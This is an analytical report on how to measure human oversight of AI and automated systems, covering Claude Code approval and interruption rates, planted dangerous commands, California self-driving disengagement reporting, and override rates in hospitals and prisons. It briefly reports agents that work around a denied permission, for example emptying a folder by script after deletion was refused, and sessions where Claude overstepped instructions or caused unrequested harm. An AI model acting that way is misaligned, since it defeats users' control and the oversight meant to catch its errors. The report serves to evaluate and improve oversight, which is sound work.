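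Evaluators should therefore report both a hit rate and a timely hit rate. If a user interrupts 12 of an agent's 20 serious errors, but five of the interruptions come after the damage, the hit rate is 60% and the timely hit rate is 35%. Lateness matters less when someone can undo the action. Anthropic examined nearly a million uses of tools by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and a rare irreversible action can still do a lot of harm.

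People sometimes discover an error only after it has caused harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an access check that an agent wrote for Lovable, a service that builds software with AI. The check's logic was reversed, so it admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

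A timely attempt to stop an agent can also fail. The same paper describes incidents in which the agent received the user's objection but the user did not regain control. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) faced a related problem with agents that look for another way to act after a user denies permission. If a user rejects a command that deletes a folder and the agent then empties the folder with a script, the log will contain an override even though the files are gone. A log of overrides should therefore record whether each one took effect.

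Stepping in too early is also a problem, since the system might have recovered by itself. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) asked people who had supervised a robot exploring an area why they stepped in. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, and one thought afterwards that he or she could have acted sooner. Experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. People may therefore intervene later either because they are slow to notice a problem or because they have a better sense of what the robot can sort out alone.

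People may not agree on the right moment to interrupt an AI system. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators applied the same rubric to a coding agent's 56 actions on one task. Each flagged between 6 and 15 actions as points where someone should have intervened, and their agreement was minimal. One task is a tiny sample, but the result supports measuring timing against the moment of irreversible harm, which is easier to establish than the ideal moment to intervene.

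### How Claude Code's users changed with experience

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on auto-approve for a whole session. The study compares users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025, and its data run into early 2026.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
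| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from checking every action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible. Interruptions rose, and we would expect them to fall if people had simply stopped paying attention.

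A rise in interruptions doesn't show that users catch a larger share of errors. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions. A user who must approve each step before it runs rejects eight of them and never needs to interrupt. On auto-approve, the same user interrupts five. The interruption rate has gone up, but the user stops three fewer harmful actions.

This switch between methods probably explains only part of the rise. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approve is on, and sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones, and a gap that wide seems unlikely.

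Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. This could explain the increase, since its data show that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. Longer turns could have a similar effect. If users interrupted at a constant rate per minute, turns about 84% longer would be enough to raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%.

Another possible explanation is that people who interrupt more often are more likely to keep using Claude Code. If half of new users interrupted 1% of turns and the other half interrupted 9%, the average would be 5%. If only the second half were still using Claude Code after several hundred sessions, the average among experienced users would be 9%, even though nobody had changed how often they interrupt.

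Better data could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Better-targeted supervision | The share of errors that new and experienced users stop in time on the same tasks, and how often they interrupt correct work |
| Less checking | Rejections and interruptions together, as a share of the agent's errors |
| Harder tasks | Interruption rates among tasks of equal difficulty |
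| Longer turns | Interruptions per hour of the agent's work |
| Different people staying on | The same users' rates over time |

Many interruptions are poor evidence that the agent made a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Others had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). An agent can reduce the need for interruptions by stopping to ask a question, which Claude Code did more often than users interrupted it.

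Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions among customers, because the staff figure is per session and tracks changes as the product improved, while the customer figure is per turn and tracks changes as users gained experience.

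Anthropic was measuring a product it sells, and it used the results to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. The approval and interruption rates come from simple counts, which leave little room for judgment. The reasons for interruptions are less certain, because Claude classified them and privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

### What a high approval rate can hide

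Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate might have risen because users became less attentive or because Claude proposed fewer bad commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review commands carefully. Suppose Jo and Karim each see 1,000 approval prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands, and each rejects 30. Jo reads every command and rejects exactly the dangerous ones. Karim doesn't read them and rejects 30 roughly at random, so he stops about one dangerous command and approves about 29. Both approve 97% of the commands. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%.

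A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the 97% figure excludes their commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without a prompt.

Users do say no to Claude in other circumstances, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for approval. But a plan is easier to read than a string of shell commands, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot dangerous commands.

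Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using a method close to the reliance drill described earlier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier rather than the user reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

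Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts. If the testers who saw a dangerous command late were otherwise similar to those who saw one early, repeated prompts made people much less careful.

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode would have let through. A person who approved prompts this carelessly would add little as a second check behind the classifier. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

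The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands, so we can't calculate their d′. If they rejected 3% of those, roughly the rate at which real users reject commands overall, their d′ was only about 0.8. Since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, a d′ that low would suggest that many testers weren't reading the prompts.

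The test also compares auto mode with a typical user rather than a careful one. In Anthropic's trial of an earlier version, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode ones, Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because people chose their own mode and we can't infer from flagged sessions how common such harm was among all sessions.

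Independent research supports the idea that approval prompts often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had too little information about what the command would do to the user's files, so some reports evidently had both problems. These reports can't show how often users catch errors, because people rarely report successful overrides. They do suggest that better prompts would help only some users, since most of the 105 cases involved people who had turned prompts off.

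Asking users whether they still check an agent's work is unlikely to measure their oversight reliably. *Let the Agent Do It?* found in interviews that repeated approvals could reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In the first study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 12 participants could describe lapses in their oversight but often hadn't noticed them at the time.

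A better test would include harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, so that it also measures false overrides. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions that an agent proposed, some unsafe and some legitimate. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. Two of the screens presented the same facts in different arrangements, so a difference in results between those two would come from the presentation alone.

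Approval rates for Claude Code will also be hard to compare over time. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users in auto mode get a prompt mainly when the classifier has blocked something. They will be asked to approve fewer routine commands, so they will probably reject a larger share of prompts even if they are no more careful than before.

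### Safety drivers and self-driving cars

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), calls such an override a disengagement. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

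The California DMV warns that its disengagement reports are not designed for comparisons between companies, though journalists and companies could easily divide miles by disengagements and rank the results. Part of the problem was that official documents described the reporting requirement differently. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the car to leave autonomous mode. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the narrower wording would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the broader description, even if their drivers behaved identically.

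The reports also left out simulations, private roads, driving in other states and commercial services running under a deployment permit. If a company moved its most reliable service from a testing permit to a deployment permit, its figures would no longer include those miles, and its disengagement rate could rise even though its cars were no worse.

The route also affects how often drivers take over. Suppose two companies use identical cars and equally cautious drivers, who take over once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. Each company drives 100,000 miles.

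| | Motorway miles | City miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 91 | 1,099 |

Company A appears almost five times as good because of where it drives. The comparison would be fair only if it were made separately for each group of similar roads. The DMV applies this principle when it decides whether truck companies may count test miles from outside California. It checks whether conditions such as road type, speed, climate and signs match.

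The takeover rate depends just as much on how readily drivers take over. A company that tells its safety drivers to act at the first doubt will report more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, and its testing may well be safer. If investors treat the takeover rate as a score, the easiest way to improve it is to make drivers wait longer. Nobody can observe what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone, just as nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A company could, however, estimate what the car would have done by replaying the scene in a simulator.

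New California rules replaced disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The state's DMV concluded, as the industry had urged it to, that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must now report.

| Permit | Reports besides collisions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Miles, hard braking, takeovers after system failures | Monthly |
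| Driverless testing | Miles, hard braking, immobilised vehicles | Monthly |
| Deployment | Miles, immobilised vehicles, takeovers after system failures in cars that rely on a human as backup | Quarterly |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, and the company must normally send that notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

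Hard braking is a useful addition because software can detect it without anyone judging whether the driver needed to step in. In its February announcement, the DMV proposed to count each time a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking per mile will still depend on where a company drives.

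A takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This excludes routine takeovers, such as those at the end of a shift, and gives companies less reason to discourage cautious takeovers. But a car with working equipment can still misjudge a cyclist's path. If the safety driver takes over early enough to avoid both a collision and hard braking, the car's mistake and the driver's correct override may not appear in the new reports.

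## What a change in override rate shows in a new environment

A safety driver's takeover rate can rise because the car, the driver or the route has changed. Override rates in hospitals and courts are just as hard to interpret when conditions change, which is also when managers most need to know whether staff have adapted. Staff have adapted if changes in their override behaviour improve the team's decisions under the new conditions.

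### Four kinds of environment change

A new environment may bring different cases, a new site or group of users, a new version of the AI, or different losses from errors. Sometimes people should respond by overriding less. The table shows this for a team that starts with a 90% accurate AI, equal losses from both kinds of error, and a d′ of 1.9. d′ measures how well people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The team starts at its best threshold for overriding, 2.11.

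| Change | Override rate if the threshold stays at 2.11 | Override rate at the new best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| AI accuracy falls to 70% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| AI accuracy rises to 97% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| New staff have a d′ of 1.0 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| A missed error becomes nine times as bad as a wrong override | 5.8% | 23.7% |
| A wrong override becomes three times as bad as a missed error | 5.8% | 2.5% |

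AI systems often do badly on cases unlike those they learned from. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) points out that these failures are hard to predict from past data, which contain few such cases. People can often adapt to such cases, and the paper cites research in which people beat algorithms at pricing unusual orders. When people handle the unfamiliar cases better than the AI, overrides should rise, but only on those cases. If a clinic starts to send a hospital more routine patients, overrides should fall. They may also need to fall if the new cases confuse the staff as much as the AI, because people who can't tell which recommendations are wrong do better to follow an AI that is usually right.

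At a new site, the AI may be less accurate because the patients or equipment differ, which is a reason to override it more. But the staff may also know less than their colleagues at the old site, which is usually a reason to override it less. It can be hard to guess which changes matter. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield under several divisions of work between a person and an AI. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others. The simulated people followed simple rules (one approver's threshold fell after each correct AI decision and rose by 20% after an encounter with a bomb), so the result doesn't predict how real teams would perform, but it is a reason to test them.

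A new AI version may be better, worse, or equally accurate but wrong about different things. If the old version made mistakes with kidney patients and the new one makes as many with children, the best override rate may not change, but people should override different recommendations. Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also require very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work with one system and 29.6% with the other.

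When only the harm from each kind of mistake changes, the AI is wrong as often as before, so any change in the override rate must come from the people. Accuracy is then the wrong measure of their performance. If missing an error becomes nine times as bad as a wrong override, the team's accuracy should fall from 92.6% to 82.9%, because the team should accept many more wrong overrides to catch more errors. If a wrong override counts as one unit of loss and a missed error as nine, overriding more often reduces the total loss from about 540 units per 1,000 recommendations to about 310.

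### Three teams whose AI gets worse

Three teams start with the same 90% accurate AI, d′ of 1.9 and threshold. Each team catches 41.8% of the AI's errors (H) and rejects 1.76% of its correct recommendations (F). The AI's accuracy then drops to 70%, while the loss from missing an error stays equal to the loss from rejecting a correct recommendation.

Team A carries on as before, so H and F don't change:

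override rate = (0.3 × 0.418) + (0.7 × 0.0176) = 0.1254 + 0.0123 = 13.8%

accuracy = (0.7 × 0.9824) + (0.3 × 0.418) = 0.6877 + 0.1254 = 81.3%

Nobody on the team has changed their behaviour, but their override rate has more than doubled because the AI is making more errors for them to catch.

Team B realises that the AI has got worse and moves to the new best threshold:

threshold = 1.9/2 + ln(0.7/0.3)/1.9 = 0.95 + 0.45 = 1.40

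At that threshold H is 69.3% and F is 8.14%, so

override rate = (0.3 × 0.693) + (0.7 × 0.0814) = 0.2079 + 0.0570 = 26.5%

accuracy = (0.7 × 0.9186) + (0.3 × 0.693) = 0.6430 + 0.2079 = 85.1%

Team C hears that the AI has got worse and starts rejecting 26.5% of its recommendations at random. H and F are then both 26.5%:

accuracy = (0.7 × 0.735) + (0.3 × 0.265) = 0.5145 + 0.0795 = 59.4%

Teams B and C have identical override rates, which rose by the same amount at the same time. But Team C is now almost 26 points less accurate than Team B and would do better to accept all of the AI's decisions. A manager who saw only the override rates would think that both teams had responded equally well.

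### A test of adaptation

We can split the change in override rate into three parts:

part due to AI accuracy = (old *a* − new *a*) × (old H − old F)

part due to H = (1 − new *a*) × (new H − old H)

part due to F = new *a* × (new F − old F)

The part due to AI accuracy is how much the override rate would have changed if people had behaved the same way. Here it is 0.2 × (0.418 − 0.0176), or 8.0 percentage points. The table gives all three parts in percentage points. Some sums are out by 0.1 because of rounding.

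| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to AI accuracy | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Due to H | 0 | +8.2 | −4.6 |
| Due to F | 0 | +4.5 | +17.3 |
| Total change in override rate | +8.0 | +20.7 | +20.7 |
| Effect of new behaviour on accuracy | 0 | +3.8 | −21.9 |

If the losses are equal, the last row equals the part due to H minus the part due to F, because extra overrides help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right. If the losses are unequal, the evaluator should multiply the part due to H by L_f and the part due to F by L_o before subtracting.

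A team has adapted if it does better than its old behaviour would have done under the new conditions. For these teams, the old behaviour would have scored 81.3%. Teams B and C both changed, but only Team B adapted, scoring 85.1%. Comparing that score with the 92.6% it achieved before would wrongly suggest that it had not adapted, because part of the fall was unavoidable.

The evaluator should also compare the team with the AI alone and with the person alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the word "synergy" for teams that beat both. The AI alone is now 70% accurate. If both answers are equally common and reviewers' suspicions come only from their own reading of each case, those with a d′ of 1.9 would be right about 83% of the time without the AI. Team A therefore beats the AI by 11 points but does slightly worse than its members would alone, while Team B beats both the AI and its own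 members working alone.

A team's accuracy can decline seriously even when its override rate doesn't change. Suppose a fourth team is so busy when the AI gets worse that H falls to 17% and F to 1%. Its accuracy falls to 74.4%, but its override rate stays at 5.8% because the team's reduced vigilance offsets the effect of the AI's extra errors.

The split has a weakness when the cases change: H will fall if the AI's new errors are subtler than its old ones, even if the reviewers are just as careful. An evaluator can check for this by giving reviewers the same set of old cases, with known answers, before and after the change. If they catch as many errors in that set as before but H has fallen in live work, the new errors are probably harder to spot.

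*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes tracking a single figure, the "reliance slope", which equals H − F. It is 0.40 for Team A, 0.61 for Team B and 0 for Team C, which ranks the three correctly. A higher slope is not always better, although Lee treats it that way. When the AI was 90% accurate, the teams could have raised their slope from 0.40 to 0.66 by lowering their threshold to 0.95, but their accuracy would have fallen from 92.6% to 82.9%. Lee also suggests measuring how far a score shifts between AI versions. A small shift is a good sign only if people should behave the same way with both versions.

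### Measuring adaptation over time

Before-and-after figures don't show how long a team took to adapt. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with autonomous systems, reports that research often neglects adaptability even though real teams need it. Four measures would cover most of what an organisation needs to know.

**Delay** is the number of decisions between the environment change and a lasting change in H or F. Counting the AI errors in that period also helps, because people can learn only from errors they find out about. Analysts usually have to estimate H and F from a moving window of recent cases, which adds to the measured delay. For example, 100 decisions after the change, half the cases in a 200-decision window still come from the old conditions.

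**Avoidable loss** is the accuracy the team gave up while it was adapting. If Team B had waited 400 decisions before changing its threshold, it would have lost 3.8 points of accuracy over that period, or about 15 correct decisions. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) instead expresses performance as a share of its level before the change. It records the deepest drop, the average shortfall, and the time until performance returns to a chosen share of its old level, such as 90%, and stays there. These measures work well for comparing two interfaces under the same change, but they can make good adaptation look like failure. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, even a team that adapted perfectly would be only 82.9% accurate, or 89.5% of its old level, so it would never count as recovered by the 90% standard. It seems better to compare the team with the best it could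 do under the new conditions, if the evaluator can estimate that.

**Targeting** is whether the new overrides fall on the cases where the AI fails. Suppose a fifth of a team's cases are now unfamiliar to the AI. It is right on only half of those, but still right on 90% of the rest. The team can use the single override threshold that works best across all cases, or lower its threshold only for the unfamiliar ones.

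| | Override rate, familiar cases | Override rate, unfamiliar cases | Override rate, all cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all cases | 9.2% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Lower threshold for unfamiliar cases only | 5.8% | 50.0% | 14.6% | 90.7% |

The overall override rates are close, but the team that targets its overrides makes about 19 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Liu found a sign of poor targeting in data from 244 people who judged art with an AI's help. Those who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42).

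**Return** is whether people go back to their old behaviour once conditions recover. If somebody repairs the AI and Team B keeps its threshold at 1.40, the team's override rate will still drop from 26.5% to 14.3%. This drop can be mistaken for a return to normal, even though the team would be 89.6% accurate, which is worse than the AI alone.

When a team fails to adapt, it also helps to ask its members how accurate they think the AI is now. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose stated belief doesn't change after feedback, those whose belief changes too little, and those whose belief changes while their reliance stays the same. If Team A's members still think the AI is 90% accurate, they need better information. If they know it is 70% accurate but rely on it as much as before, a briefing about accuracy probably won't help, and the manager should find out what makes overriding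 difficult.

### How few errors a short trial yields

Suppose a hospital tries to detect Team B's adaptation by checking 100 recommendations before the change and 100 after it. The AI will make about 10 errors in the first batch and 30 in the second. If the team catches 4 of the 10 and 21 of the 30, its measured hit rate rises from 40% to 70%. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 12% to 74% and from 51% to 85%, so the hospital can't be confident that the team's hit rate has changed.

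To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in H from 42% to 69%, the hospital would need about 50 AI errors in each period. That means about 500 recommendations while the AI is 90% accurate and about 170 once it is 70% accurate. Detecting a rise from 42% to 52% would take about 390 errors in each period, or 3,900 recommendations at 90% accuracy. These figures are based on the assumption that every decision is independent. If a few reviewers make all the decisions, the hospital will need larger samples.

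Experiments usually have far fewer errors per person. Each session in *Adjust for Trust* had 30 problems and an AI that was 71% or 64% accurate, which gives about 9 or 11 errors. In two of the studies that Liu reanalyses, each participant saw five misleading recommendations, and a third, on chess, had ten trials after the AI's quality changed. Researchers can learn about the average person by pooling hundreds of participants, but they can say little about any one participant. With five errors, a person's measured hit rate can only be a multiple of 20%.

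The false-override rate is much easier to estimate than the rate at which people override wrong recommendations, since most recommendations are correct. In a short trial, the harm from extra overrides will therefore tend to show up before the benefit does. Planted errors can make up for the shortage of wrong recommendations, if they resemble the errors the AI makes under the new conditions.

### What else can change the rate

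Staff turnover can change an override rate even if no individual behaves differently, just as a change in who keeps using Claude Code could raise its interruption rate. The best remedy is to compare the same people before and after. If too many have left, the old and new staff can judge the same cases. Hardyman and Austin (2021), in *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide for American prison agencies, recommend a similar check on staff who score prisoners for risk. Several staff rescore a random sample of 25–50 assessments, and they should agree on the overall custody level in at least 90% of them. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate. If staff agree on 45 of 50 cases, the true rate of agreement could be from 78% to 97%.

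A heavier workload may make people check less, and adapting to a new environment can add work. If each override takes ten minutes, Team B's overrides will take 44 hours per 1,000 recommendations, compared with about 10 hours before. Managers need to allow for this extra time, and evaluators should record how many cases each reviewer handles per hour and compare periods with similar workloads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where an organisation judges staff by how much they process, overriding should not harm their careers. It also recommends training them on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Time spent is a poor measure of good checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

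Late outcomes can make recent overrides look worse than old ones. If an AI's mistakes take up to six months to discover, most of last month's wrong recommendations will still count as correct, and overrides of them will count as wrong. The evaluator should allow the same follow-up period for old and recent decisions, or have experts review a random sample from each. Lee suggests using disagreements or referrals to a supervisor as temporary substitutes for outcomes. These can give early warning, but a rise in disagreements is what the evaluator is trying to explain. Delay also makes it harder for staff to adapt. The participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) got better at judging when an AI was right, but they learned the answer immediately after each judgement.

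An override rate can change because the mix of cases has changed, just as a safety driver's takeover rate can change with the route. Calculating the rates separately for each type of case, then averaging them using the same mix for both periods, corrects for this. Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment with 258 people shows how raw figures can mislead. The accuracy of people's first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, varied across six versions of the task. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of their final answers varied in much the same way, from 21% to 72%, which made people seem much more vulnerable to bad advice in some versions than in others. After Liu adjusted for the first answers, the apparent effect of task complexity was no longer statistically significant.

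### Target rates and warning bands

A manager who learns that Team B overrides 26.5% of recommendations might make that rate a target for Team A. The easiest way for Team A to meet it is to keep its existing overrides and add some at random. Its accuracy would then fall from 81.3% to 73.8%, because most of the recommendations it had been accepting were correct. A maximum rate can also do harm. If Team B could override no more than 15% of recommendations, its accuracy could reach at most 82.0% instead of 85.1%. Virginia's pretrial officers have a 15% cap and sometimes get around it by adjusting the entries used to calculate the score.

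Hardyman and Austin's general standard is that staff should use their discretion to depart from the scored custody level for 5–15% of a prison's population, with about half of the changes up and half down. They reason that too many overrides make decisions inconsistent, while staff who hardly ever override may not be using their professional judgement. They also list high override rates among the reasons agencies have reassessed the scoring system, so a rate outside the range can indicate a problem with the system rather than the staff.

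A fixed range does not suit every environment, because the best rate depends on the AI's accuracy, the staff's skill and the harm that errors cause. In the first table above, only the starting conditions have a best rate between 5% and 15%. Team A's rate of 13.8% falls inside the range and would raise no alarm, even though the AI's errors have tripled and the team has not responded. Team B's rate falls outside the range and would raise an alarm, although the team responded correctly. Team C's rate would raise the same alarm. The rule that half of all overrides should go in each direction is also doubtful if a score is wrong more often in one direction. Hardyman and Austin report that agencies are concerned about scoring systems that place women at too high a level. In a women's prison with that problem, most warranted overrides would move women to a lower level.

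An extreme rate can still be worth investigating. UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* reports that in February 2024, 65% of one group of 688 prisoners scored at the lowest custody level, but only 4% were living under it. At least 417 people were therefore at a higher level than their score indicated. These figures don't separate discretionary overrides from mandatory ones, so they can't show whether staff distrusted the score. They do show that prisoners who scored at the lowest level were rarely placed there.

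A warning band makes more sense if the organisation calculates it from its own H, F and AI accuracy, and recalculates it whenever conditions change. If a team expects to override 5.8% of 1,000 recommendations a month, its rate would usually vary by chance between about 4.3% and 7.2%. Team A's 13.8% would set off an alarm in the first month, and a check of the AI's recommendations would soon reveal the cause. The alarm should lead to a review of cases without an automatic penalty, because staff who expect a penalty will learn to keep their rate inside the band. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also argues that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that organisations should combine such figures with case reviews.

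Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Someone who agrees with a very accurate AI 99% of the time would not be flagged if there was evidence that they had checked its output. In *Human review*, the ICO also tells organisations to log what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. The log should cover a sample of the recommendations reviewers accepted as well as those they overrode, because Team A's mistakes are mostly among the ones it accepted.

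## Do people adjust their overrides when conditions change?

Few studies measure adaptation directly, but several show what people do when an AI is wrong and nobody has warned them. The results are mixed. In one pair of experiments, most physicians didn't learn from their own patients that an AI's labels were meaningless. But child-protection workers compensated for faulty risk scores, possibly without knowing the scores were faulty.

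### Physicians and the meaningless labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online research. They analysed the answers of 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in a second. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". Right after each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

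The labels were uninformative in both experiments. In Experiment 1, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In Experiment 2, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The AI was equally unreliable throughout, so the experiments test whether people discover that an AI is unreliable, not whether they notice a change in its reliability.

| | Exp. 1, high | Exp. 1, low | Exp. 2, high | Exp. 2, low |
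|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the share of patients treated, which measures behaviour, the ratings are opinions that the physicians gave once, after the last patient. Physicians in Experiment 1 also rated the reliability of the AI's classification from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.65, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Since nobody answered this question before seeing any patients, it can't show whether the evidence had lowered anyone's opinion of the AI. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable also didn't follow its labels significantly more. Vinas and colleagues dropped the question from Experiment 2.

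The gap in treatment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it looks, because it averages all 60 decisions, including the earliest ones, when no physician could have known that the labels were wrong. A physician who treated 22% of the "low" patients in the first half and 89% in the second would average 56%, despite having learned quickly. Treating a "low" patient may also not count as an override, because the AI gave a label and not an instruction. The final ratings are stronger evidence, because physicians who had realized the labels were wrong would have rated the drug equally for both groups, and the average ratings were about 20 points apart.

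Participants usually had enough evidence to tell that the labels were misleading. In Experiment 1, the average physician treated about 17 "low" patients, of whom about 12 would have recovered. That result is 26 times as likely if treated "low" patients recover 70% of the time, like the others, as it is if they recover only 40% of the time. But a physician who trusted the label and treated only six "low" patients would typically have seen four recover, which is just over twice as likely at the 70% rate. Following the AI therefore reduced the evidence against it, much as detaining a defendant prevents anyone from observing what he would have done if released.

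In Experiment 1, following the AI also produced evidence that seemed to support it. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" ones recovered, because physicians gave the drug to more of the "high" patients. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. Following the AI could not produce this misleading evidence in Experiment 2, where 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physician did, yet the gap in the ratings was slightly larger.

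The useless drug may have received high ratings partly because some physicians took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%. This would explain a rating of 67.6, but not why the same drug got 47.2 for patients with a different label.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. Physicians learn to follow validated protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians had no charts, no knowledge of the disease and no information about the AI's accuracy. In earlier experiments by the same team, anonymous internet users behaved in much the same way, even though nobody presented the labels as an AI's work. Medical training seems to have made little difference, and people may have been deferring to a label more than to an AI.

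### Cases unlike the AI's training data

In an older set of experiments, the AI became less accurate because the cases differed from its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built simple statistical models for three prediction tasks and deliberately left part of the population out of the training data. In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, with help from a model trained only on defendants aged 25 or older. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the model was trained only on defendants aged 26 or older. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short online biography, and the model was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

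Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Everyone judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. The table shows the accuracy of the AI alone and of people without its help.

| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, familiar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
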